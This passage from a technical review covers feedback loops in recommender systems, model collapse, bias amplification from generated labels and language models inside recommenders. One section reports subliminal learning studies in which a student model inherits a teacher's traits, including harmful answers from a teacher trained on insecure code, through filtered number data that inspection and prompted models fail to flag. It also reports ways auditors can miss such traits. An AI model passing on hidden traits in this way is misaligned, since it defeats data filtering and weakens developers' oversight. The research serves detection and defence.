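where d is the number of different items the person has consumed and w̄ is the average count per item. Someone who bought four items twice each scores 0. Someone who bought one item five times and three others once each scores 24 / (2 × 16 × 2) = 0.375. Applying the same formula to the total sales of every item gives the collective Gini. A higher value means less diversity in both cases. User similarity is the Jaccard index averaged over all pairs of users.

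| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini as adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Slight changes, mostly downwards by full adoption | Sharp fall with all eight recommenders |
| Collective Gini as adoption rises | Rises with most recommenders, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Small changes, often highest at middle rates |
| User similarity as adoption rises | More than doubles with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rises by about 15% at most, and falls slightly with ItemKNN |
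| Individual Gini over 24 months at a fixed rate | Rises at every rate | Rises at every rate |
| Collective Gini over 24 months at a fixed rate | Rises, then slows | Rises, then slows |
| User similarity over 24 months at a fixed rate | Rises | Almost flat |

In one Amazon example with SpectralCF, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. On Last.fm, the top artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners.

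The recommenders' test scores from before the simulated months help explain the contrast. On Amazon, SpectralCF's recommendations to all users together covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%. These three systems concentrated sales most. ItemKNN covered 61%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57%.

A shop that recommends only 25 of its 1,448 items will concentrate its sales even if it never retrains the recommender. Chaney and colleagues included a recommender trained only once, but this simulation retrained every recommender monthly, so it can't show how much the feedback loop added. The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 is best read as the combined effect of narrow recommendations and the feedback loop.

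### The diversity paradox

Researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for a pattern in which recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. Both can happen at once because people can each broaden their consumption by turning to the same items, as listeners do when a service moves them to the same ten chart-topping genres.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation, which used only Amazon data and produced this pattern with most recommenders. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the individual Gini fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, while collective diversity fell by as much as 28%. For people who bought little, the variety of their purchases barely changed.

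In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the paradox arises largely from comparing different adoption rates at the end of the simulation. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell month after month. Higher adoption gave users a more varied starting point but did not stop the decline. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

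That conclusion is too strong because individual diversity declined even at an adoption rate of zero, where simulated users never follow recommendations. The recommender can't have caused that part of the decline.

One likely cause is the rule for independent choices. The simulated user first considers a set of candidates, of which 40% are the most popular items overall, 40% are the user's own most frequent choices and 20% are unfamiliar. Each candidate then gets a value

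V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

where c is the user's average activity, G is the user's own Gini coefficient, s is the item's total popularity and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ represents the user's tendency to explore. Since c is the same for every item, it cancels out. Without the rarity bonus and the noise, the chance is proportional to

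(1 + s)^(G/τ)

This is almost the same as the urn rule for songs, with G/τ as the exponent that sets the strength of the feedback. As a user's consumption becomes more uneven, G rises and popular items attract that user more strongly. The independent shoppers thus have their own feedback loop. The formula has no term for a user's liking for a particular item, and personal habit enters only through the list of candidates.

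The measure may also contribute to the monthly rise. It considers only items that a person has already consumed, so trying something new can count as a loss of diversity. A person who has bought two items five times each scores 0. If that person then tries three new items once each, the score rises to 0.37. The score can also rise over time while habits stay the same. Someone who always makes 70% of their purchases from one item, 20% from another and 10% from a third scores 0 after buying each once, and about 0.4 after a hundred purchases. If the counts run over a person's whole history, as the definition implies, some of the monthly rise would appear even for people whose habits never change.

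At full adoption, the simulation does not use its rule for independent choices, yet individual diversity still fell, so the recommender, the measure or both must be responsible. A run that tracked how many new items each person tried per month would help separate their effects.

To estimate what the recommender changed, one should compare different adoption rates in the same month, though Barlacchi and colleagues regard this comparison as misleading. After 24 months, individual listening on Last.fm was still more evenly spread at full adoption than at zero, but with SpectralCF this gain came from people redistributing their plays among artists they already knew. On Amazon the gain was small.

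Even this comparison depends on how the simulation models a shopper who chooses without recommendations. If real people left alone choose more varied things than the simulated shopper does, the recommender would add less to individual diversity than the simulation suggests, or even reduce it. Field experiments can test this with real customers.

The evidence on collective concentration depends less on how simulated users choose items. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach let simulated users pick any of the top 30 recommendations with equal probability, and some recommenders still lost diversity and gained popularity bias over time. Similar patterns therefore appear whether users choose by position, by taste and position, by the recommender's scores or at random from a list, but not with every algorithm. Holzleitner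 and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of 12 algorithms in which systems with similar accuracy developed very different biases.

### Simulated users built from language models

Formulas like these leave out a post's content. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced them with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 500 users of a small social network. The researchers based each user's age, income, religion, party and interests on a respondent to a large American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could write posts about news headlines, repost each other's posts and follow one another.

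The network split along party lines. Its E–I index, which compares links between groups with links within them, averaged −0.84, where −1 means that all links are within groups. By the index's usual definition, this means about 92% of links joined users from the same political group. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and users with more partisan profiles had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

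Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform partly relied on recommendation, although they write that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms. Half of each user's ten-post feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts. A version that showed those posts in chronological order gives better evidence. The division between parties did not weaken, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. In this simulation, ranking by engagement explains much of the inequality in attention, while the echo chamber comes from whom the users choose to follow. The researchers measured links and reposts, so the result does not show whether anyone's opinions became more extreme.

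They also tried five other changes:

- Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality by less than the chronological feed did.
- Showing more posts from political opponents changed little, because users continued to engage mostly with their own side.
- Promoting posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning moved the E–I index to −0.74, the largest improvement, but made attention slightly more unequal.
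- Hiding follower and repost counts had little effect on the structure of the network.
- Hiding user biographies also had little effect.

The simulation's results may reflect stereotypes in the language model. The model is given a description of a Republican or a Democrat and used to choose whom that person would follow, so if its choices exaggerate party loyalty, the network will too. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models have embedded social biases and that the simulation is difficult to validate. They found the same qualitative patterns with two other language models, so the patterns are not a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three models may share the same exaggeration.

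Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, summarise further objections from earlier research, which found that language models' answers vary less than those of real people, produce different statistical relationships and can change when the same test is repeated. They then checked their own simulated users against a field experiment in which real people's YouTube recommendations contained more news. They added two or four news posts to each feed of 5,679 agents, left the feeds of 2,447 others unchanged, and compared the effect with that of the field experiment.

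When the researchers added two posts to the feed, the share of news in the agents' activity rose by 1.33 percentage points for each extra point of news in the feed. When they added four, it rose by 1.11 points. Among real people, the share of news in their viewing rose by 1.36 points. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between different activities on different platforms, and the total effects differed (7 and 11 points for the agents, 16 for people). The simulation also had no personalisation or feedback loop, so the match doesn't validate simulations of repeated retraining.

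Moving news to the top of the feed increased the agents' engagement with it far more than adding posts did. People also pay most attention to the top of a feed, because they scroll down from there. The agents received all 40 posts at once as a single text, so they may have favored the top for a different reason: language models are known to treat the beginning of a long text differently from the middle. Li and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the size of this effect.

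### From mechanism to prediction

Winecoff and colleagues contrast two famous models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated it with measurements from the bay, so that engineers could use it to judge a proposed dam. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has very little in common with a real city, but it shows that a simple preference about one's neighbours is enough to divide a whole population.

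Most recommender simulations are like Schelling's. Researchers can use them to show that retraining is sufficient to make users converge under stated conditions, to follow the process for years, and to rerun an entire population with and without a recommender. That comparison is difficult on a live platform because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, people in a control group are still influenced by the choices of those who receive recommendations.

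Predicting the size of an effect on real people would require calibration like that of the Bay model. In two Amazon simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the effect on individual diversity was 11–35% in one and mild in the other, which used a different sample of users, period and set of recommenders. The adoption rate would be a good parameter to calibrate first, but a purchase history does not record which purchases followed a recommendation. Earlier feedback loops also affect the starting data. Chaney and colleagues note that MovieLens is itself a recommendation site, so the ratings Mansoury and colleagues used to start their simulation already reflected its recommendations.

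## Laboratory experiments on models trained on other models' outputs

In the simulations above, a simulated user responded to one model's output, and the next round of training used those responses. Researchers can also leave out the user and train a model directly on text, images or labels that another model produced. Over many generations of such training, models can lose the rarer parts of the original data, which is one form of model collapse. In a single generation, a model can pick up a trait of the model that produced its data, even when the data have no visible connection to that trait.

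### Model collapse in a bell curve

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, whose two parameters are its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a researcher measures the lengths of 100 songs and fits a bell curve to them. The researcher then discards the songs, draws 100 new lengths from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process.

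The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does. With n samples, the estimate is therefore only (n − 1)/n of the true variance on average, so

expected variance after t fits = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 songs, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, because each curve inherits the sampling errors of all the earlier ones. After 100 generations, its expected squared distance from the true mean is 63% of the original variance, equal to the expected loss in variance. The shrinking variance affects unusual songs most. If the variance fell to 37% and the mean stayed in place, songs more than two original standard deviations from the average would go from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 1,000.

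Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which stops the average variance across runs from shrinking. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a proof that the variance still goes to zero eventually, so the correction doesn't prevent collapse. The average stays at 100% of the original variance only because a few runs end up with very large variances. A typical run has about 36% left after 100 generations, compared with 13% under maximum likelihood.

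Categories can disappear faster. If 1% of songs are polkas, a sample of 100 songs contains no polkas 37% of the time, and a model fitted to that sample will never generate one. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a language model trained only on its own output ends up assigning all the probability to a single outcome. Chance determines which outcome remains, and each outcome's probability of remaining equals its initial share, so it is usually a common one.

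Inspecting a single generation would reveal almost nothing about the loss, because an estimate of variance from 100 samples is typically off by about 14%, far more than the 1% of variance lost in each round, and every generated song length looks plausible. Detecting the loss would require comparing several generations with the original data or a good summary of that data.

### Replacing data and accumulating data

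Shumailov and colleagues ran this experiment with language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and so on. They measured perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next word are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

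When no original articles remained in the training data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Their theory, as summarised by Xie and Hu, identifies three sources of error: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Only the first occurs in the bell curve example.

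Discarding all earlier data in each round is called the "replace" design. The alternative, "accumulate", keeps the original data and every later batch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two designs mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. If E is the test error of the first model, trained on real data, then after t generations

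replace: error = t × E

accumulate: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

When data accumulate, the batch added in generation i makes up 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds E/i² to the error, where E is the starting error. After ten generations, the error is 10E if each generation's data replace the last, but at most 1.64E if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on short children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting real stories when the data were replaced, but not when they accumulated.

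The bell curve behaves similarly. According to a formula that Qiao and colleagues take from earlier work, the expected variance under accumulation with batches of 100 settles at about 98% of its starting value. The drawback is that training takes more resources each round because the training set grows. Developers can instead train on a fixed-size sample from the accumulated pool, and Qiao and colleagues cite experiments in which this also reduced collapse.

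### How much real data is enough

Developers who collect data from the web get a mixture of new human work and machine output, often without labels to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for a bell curve in several dimensions. Each round adds a mixed batch to the pool, and the next model treats all the samples alike. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if this sum, taken over all rounds, is infinite:

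Σ (real share of the new batch) × (size of the new batch / size of the whole pool)

With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t in round t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. A share of 1/ln(t + 2), about 11% in round 10,000, is still enough, but a share of 1/√t, 1% in that round, shrinks too fast.

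Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If less than half of each batch is generated data, the error in the mean shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above one half, it shrinks more slowly as the generated share rises. Halving the mean squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, 32 times as much when 90% is generated, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is. In a simulation that began with 20 real samples and added 10 samples per round, the error rose by 25% before falling when 90% of the new data was generated. With no new real data, it rose by 74% and stayed there.

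These numbers also show that the benefit of identifying generated data, for instance with watermarks or records of origin, depends on its share of the pool. In a pool of a million samples of which 90–95% are generated, perfect identification would improve the estimate of the mean as much as having about a thousand times more real data. When less than half of the pool is generated, the gain is limited.

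Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In every run that received new real images, the quality score stayed better than its starting value. But when generated images made up a large share, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest the simple model and training method may be responsible.

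*Model Collapse Is Avoidable* considers only errors that come from finite samples, and a growing pool averages these out. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, deal with errors that the model itself makes in each round. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. In this study, each round mixes fresh real data with samples from the latest model and discards everything older. Provided that the errors are small, one made m rounds ago contributes to the present gap from the true data in proportion to

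(1 − fresh share)^(2m)

With 10% fresh data, an error still has 12% of its original weight after ten rounds. With 50%, it has about a millionth. If each round adds the same error, the total levels off at around 5.3 times that amount with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%, up to constants that the theory doesn't specify. The total error does not shrink to zero as long as each round adds new errors of at least some minimum size. A downstream model may therefore carry an upstream fault for many rounds after engineers have fixed it, unless they also remove the affected data.

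Filtering the generated data can make matters worse. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks generated records against its own patients, who are not typical of the whole population. In their model, each round keeps only the samples closest to such a local reference. Each sample that passes the filter looks good, but removing the others moves the mean to the reference and reduces the variance to zero, even when the developers accumulate all the data.

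### What counts as collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature, some of which conflict. They argued that many of the more alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers throwing away all their earlier data.

For bell curves, whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Qiao and colleagues define it as vanishing variance and conclude that accumulation prevents it. Turgeman and Tirer ask whether the model converges to the truth, and accumulation without new real data fails that test. The two papers agree on the mathematics. In the table, "yes" means the procedure collapses under the definition at the top of the column.

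| Procedure | Variance goes to zero | Average error grows without limit | Model never converges to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace (dividing by n − 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate, adding only generated data | No | No | Yes |
| Accumulate, with a fixed share of new real data | No | No | No |
| Accumulate, with biased selection | Yes | No | Yes |

In some failures, a model's outputs spread out instead of narrowing. When Khelifa and colleagues retrained a diffusion model on clusters of points with only 10% fresh data, the samples spread outwards over 20 generations. Monitoring only for a loss of variety would not have detected this.

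The middle of the table is the most relevant to recommenders, because people keep supplying new data. But in all these results, "real data" means independent samples from the original distribution, whereas clicks depend on what the system showed. New clicks therefore don't guarantee convergence unless the platform shows some items at random or corrects for each item's probability of being shown.

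### When generated labels amplify a bias

A model can also generate only the labels for photos or posts that come from people. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a system in which each round adds some examples labeled by people and others labeled by the current model. They tracked a bias statistic, such as how often a model predicts that the person in a picture is a woman.

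In these experiments, amplification depended on whether the model's outputs resembled random draws from its training labels. Suppose annotators label 60% of a set of unclear photos of cooks "woman". A model that outputs "woman" for 60% of similar photos leaves the proportion unchanged. Another model can be equally confident about each photo but always choose the likelier label. It then outputs "woman" for all of them, and its labels push the next training set further toward "woman".

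The bias can stay bounded even when the model is imperfect. Let each round add m human labels and k model labels, and suppose that a model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ. Once the system settles, the data exceed the human level of bias by at most (k/m) × δ, and the model adds another δ, so

excess bias of the model ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

If a model adds at most 2 percentage points and there are four model labels for every human one, the excess can't go above 10 points. Without new human labels, there is no such limit. In experiments with image classification, the labelling of roles in pictures and text generation, models that behaved more like random samplers were more stable, which supported the theory.

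As with collapse, someone checking the labels one at a time would find nothing wrong, since "woman" is a reasonable label for each unclear photo. The bias appears only when one compares the label totals with those for human labels on similar material. The closest parallel in a deployed recommender is Kuaishou's reward model, whose predictions replace missing user reactions. By this reasoning, the important quantities are how much those predictions exaggerate patterns in the data and how many real reactions enter each round. A feed that always shows the highest-scoring items also resembles the model that always picks the more likely label, although people still supply the responses to the feed.

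### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of inheritance between models called subliminal learning. It occurs during distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. This inheritance is much harder to see than errors in generated labels, which are visible in the totals.

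In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model instructed to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, 23–38% of the total depending on the teacher. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

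Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other preferences, and all ten students, five tested on animals and five on trees, came to favour their teacher's choice more. Students of a teacher without such an instruction showed no comparable shift, so the training format was not the cause. Training on numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make students choose the target more often either. The effect became much weaker when the researchers shuffled the numbers, which suggests that much of the signal was in their order.

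More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws. Earlier work had shown that this training also makes a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. This teacher then generated number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on these sequences gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. A filter removed 56% of that teacher's output for being wrong or suspicious, but about 8% of the student's answers were still harmful.

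Several results suggest that the trait was not passed on through subtle hints that the filters missed. Manual inspection found no such hints, and a language model prompted to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. The trait also did not pass reliably between different models, though it should have if the numbers contained hints with an ordinary meaning. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

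### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for much of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher takes a small training step ε × Δ_T towards some trait. For any input, let g be the direction in which changing the weights raises the model's output fastest. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε(g · Δ_T), where the dot measures how far two directions agree. To close this gap, the student moves along g in proportion to the gap. In the simplest case, with one output and squared error, its step is

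Δ_S = average over inputs of ε(g · Δ_T)g

Comparing this with the teacher's step gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = ε × average of (g · Δ_T)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's trait. Unless the square is exactly zero, a small enough training step moves the student closer to the trait, whatever the inputs are. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start with different weights, because the gap between their outputs then mostly reflects the differences in those weights.

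Cloud and colleagues added 50 outputs with no assigned meaning to a small image classifier and trained it, as the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student model to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised digits with high accuracy, although it had never seen one in training. This worked when the student had the same starting weights as the teacher or, to a lesser extent, when it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

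The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs, while the language experiments used many steps on filtered samples of text. The theorem makes the effect unsurprising but doesn't predict its size or which traits will pass to the student.

### A fragile effect or a general one?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a popular method that takes relatively little compute. It freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

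The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with Qwen's default opening instruction, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test included that instruction, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out. An auditor could therefore miss an inherited trait by testing a model under conditions slightly different from those used in training.

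*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. The paper explains the effect as the transfer of a single direction in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts that activity, and a student trained on the numbers the model then generates learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. Directions from OLMo, another open model, did not help to predict Qwen's numbers, which would explain why unrelated models don't pass on traits.

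Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with both papers about what is necessary for traits to pass between models. They trained many students from the small Pythia and OLMo model families and compared them with control students. They found that traits passed when they trained all the weights without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs.

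The size of the effect varied greatly, however. When a Pythia teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students beat every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of the students beat every control, typically by 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

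These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Tang and colleagues measured small changes in the probability of a word, while Nief and colleagues counted words in generated answers, where a change of 0.8 points would be hard to notice. Nief and colleagues also used 10,000 examples at every rank, and training all of a model's weights may require more data or different settings. Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger when the data are sampled numbers, but the effect can occur without them.

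Experiments with distillation from probabilities weaken the case for relying on different starting weights to stop preferences passing from teacher to student. In this method, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every possible next word, which carries more information than a single sampled word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and did not pass consistently more easily between models from the same origin.

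### Searching for an inherited trait

Simple statistics sometimes capture part of the signal. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that matched the teacher's data only in how often each number appeared. These sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A frequency count might therefore help identify a suspicious dataset, but only if data from the same model without the trait is available for comparison, and it would not show what the trait is.

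*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the trait can be recovered from the teacher's outputs. The teacher's number sequences are slightly easier to predict given its hidden instruction, so one can search for the instruction that predicts them best. The method first finds a string of numbers that works like an instruction, then has the same model put it into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. It also worked on data from which students had failed to pick up the trait, so a student's normal behaviour doesn't prove that the data are clean.

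This search needs access to the inner workings of the model that generated the data, which a company that buys data or takes it from the web may not have. The company could examine the student instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes that LoRA makes to the student's weights, without using the training data.

Testing a student only for the teacher's known fault may also miss what the student has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The effect also extends beyond simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to reproduce the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's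 outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher.

None of these student models was a recommender. The closest practical match would be a company distilling a large ranking model into a smaller one, especially if the small model learns from the large one's predicted probabilities. Successive versions of a ranker may also share starting weights. The risk looks lower when a ranker uses profiles or interactions written by a language model, since the two models usually have different designs and starting weights. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with number data, when the designs differed, only 14% of students beat every control, typically by 2.5 points. However, an ordinary mistake in a profile, such as a wrong interest, can reach the ranker without any hidden signal.

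## Experiments with language models inside recommender systems

Language models now write user profiles, supply training data and rank items inside recommenders. Researchers can count the mistakes a model makes in each task, then retrain the system several times to see whether the mistakes fade, persist or grow.

### Where the language model sits

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) found 116 studies from leading conferences on recommenders built around language models. Four were from 2023, 40 from 2025, and 39 from the first five months of 2026. The paper tested three common uses of language models in recommenders.

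Some systems use a language model to invent interactions for new products, which have no clicks for a recommender to learn from. In the method that Park and colleagues tested, the language model reads a user's history and chooses which of two new products the user would prefer. The system then adds the choice to the training data as if the user had made it. If the language model tends to pick thrillers, the data will contain thriller purchases that nobody made.

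Other systems use a language model to write user profiles. The model reads a user's history and describes their favourite genres, and sometimes their age, gender and occupation. Software turns the description into numbers that the recommender takes as input. A mistake in the profile can influence every recommendation that user gets, and the user's responses to those recommendations become the next round of training data.

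A language model can also do the ranking itself, either by reordering a conventional recommender's list or by writing out the titles of items to recommend. Its mistakes directly affect what users see. Those mistakes enter the training data when users click on the items it chose or have no chance to click on the ones it left out.

### Five periods of retraining

For the EchoTrace simulation, Park and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens, book purchases from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp. They trained each system on the interactions before a cut-off date and divided the rest of the timeline into five equal periods. In each period, the system recommended to each active user as many items as that user had actually consumed. The simulation added all these recommendations to the user's history as if the user had consumed them, then retrained the system.

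GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented the interactions and wrote the profiles. OPT-6.7B, a model that Meta released in 2022, did the ranking.

MovieLens users had stated their age, gender and occupation, so the researchers could check those parts of the profiles. They also gave the model the same input twice to see whether it would give the same answer.

| Inferred attribute | Wrong | Different on a second run |
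|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93% | 15% |
| Age | 74% | 21% |
| Gender | 25% | 2% |

Guessing at random among MovieLens's 21 occupation categories would be wrong about 95% of the time, and calling every user a man would be wrong about 28% of the time. By those standards, the model learned almost nothing about occupation or gender from people's film histories. But some of the occupation errors come from mismatched vocabulary. The model described many users as film critics, which isn't a MovieLens category, so the answer would count as wrong even for a user who had chosen "writer".

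Taste matters more to a recommender than occupation does, but there were no correct answers to check the inferred tastes against. On a second run, the inferred favourite genres changed for 4% of MovieLens users and the inferred disliked genres changed for 14%.

The ranking model recommended some items that did not exist. They made up 4.1% of its recommendations for films, 7.4% for books and 13.1% for Yelp, where they included a restaurant called "BistroChili's". A company could remove them by checking each title against its catalogue, but it has no similar list for checking claims about a user's tastes, such as a dislike of horror films.

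In all three datasets, the systems using invented interactions or written profiles recommended items that were more popular than those users had actually chosen. The ranking model left popularity about the same or slightly reduced it. Park and colleagues suggest that the non-existent items it included may have made the lists look more varied than they were.

Over the five periods, most of these errors persisted without growing much. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%. The share of users whom the model classified as men rose from 85.9% to 86.8% in MovieLens and fell from 12.4% to 11.9% among the book buyers. The evidence of amplification is stronger for popularity, where the gap between recommendations and real choices kept widening.

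### Two groups of users moving apart

The recommender represents each user as a point in an abstract space, where nearby users are supposed to have similar tastes. Park and colleagues divided the users into two groups by their positions in the last period, then traced the same users back to the first. When the language model ranked films, the distance between the centres of the groups rose from 3.73 in the first period to 9.29 in the last. The other systems with language models showed similar trends. LightGCN, a conventional recommender that learns only from who consumed what, showed weak separation or none.

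This is partly due to how the researchers formed the groups. They chose the division that best separated users at the end, so the same groups would tend to look closer together earlier even if every user had moved at random. However, they used the same procedure for LightGCN, so the grouping method is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Distance also depends on the scale of the space. If retraining had stretched the whole space by a factor of 2.5, the distance between the groups would have risen by the same factor, even if no two users had moved apart relative to the rest. Dividing that distance by the spread within the groups would rule out this explanation.

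It is also unclear what distinguishes the two groups in the language-model system. One group was much larger than the other, but they had almost the same favourite genres, similar amounts of history and recommendations of similar popularity. In LightGCN, the two groups had different favourite genres. The researchers found no divergence in the tastes of the language-model system's users, although the study describes the outcome as polarisation.

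Park and colleagues suspect that the ranking model had come to rely on its own earlier recommendations. They looked at attention, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input. For 86–92% of users, the item in their history that received the most attention was one the simulation had inserted.

### When half of the interactions are real

In the main experiment, people consume everything the system recommends and nothing else. The researchers call this a stress test, and it is far from ordinary behaviour. In the six-month audit of a news app, only 11% of clicked articles were on the reader's list for that day.

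They therefore ran a second version in which half of the new interactions came from what people had really consumed. The biases and invented items persisted but were generally weaker. In the film data, recall (the share of users' real choices that the system recommended) rose by 24%, whereas in the main experiment it had fallen by up to 6% over the five periods. This agrees with the laboratory work on model collapse, where a steady supply of real data also limited errors.

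The share of users whose most-attended item was an inserted one fell to 45–65%, a little over half the earlier figure, when the simulation inserted half as many items. A model that attended most to recent history, whatever its origin, would produce much the same pattern. Showing that the model favours its own output would require comparing inserted and real items of the same age.

Park and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B. Both still made up occupations, such as "film enthusiast", so the problem with profiles isn't confined to one model. These checks covered only the generated content. The figures for non-existent items and for the distance between groups come from a ranker based on a four-year-old model, and a ranker based on a current model might do considerably better.

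Another simulation suggests the opposite. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two generative recommenders with two conventional ones over 15 rounds of retraining. The generative recommenders represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate the codes one after another, much as a language model generates words. Language models simulated 5,000 users shopping for office products and 20,000 shopping for toys. Each simulated user chose one item from every list.

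The generative recommenders generally showed each user a wider range of items than the conventional ones did, and users became alike more slowly. Larger models preserved more variety. Codes based on patterns of past interactions led to more narrowing than codes based on what the items were. But the generative systems had their own feedback loop, in which the range of codes they produced could shrink from round to round.

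The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues measured what users saw and let them ignore most of a list, while Park and colleagues measured positions inside the model and had users accept everything. But together the studies give little support to the general claim that recommenders built on language-model technology narrow people's choices more than older ones do.

### Source bias

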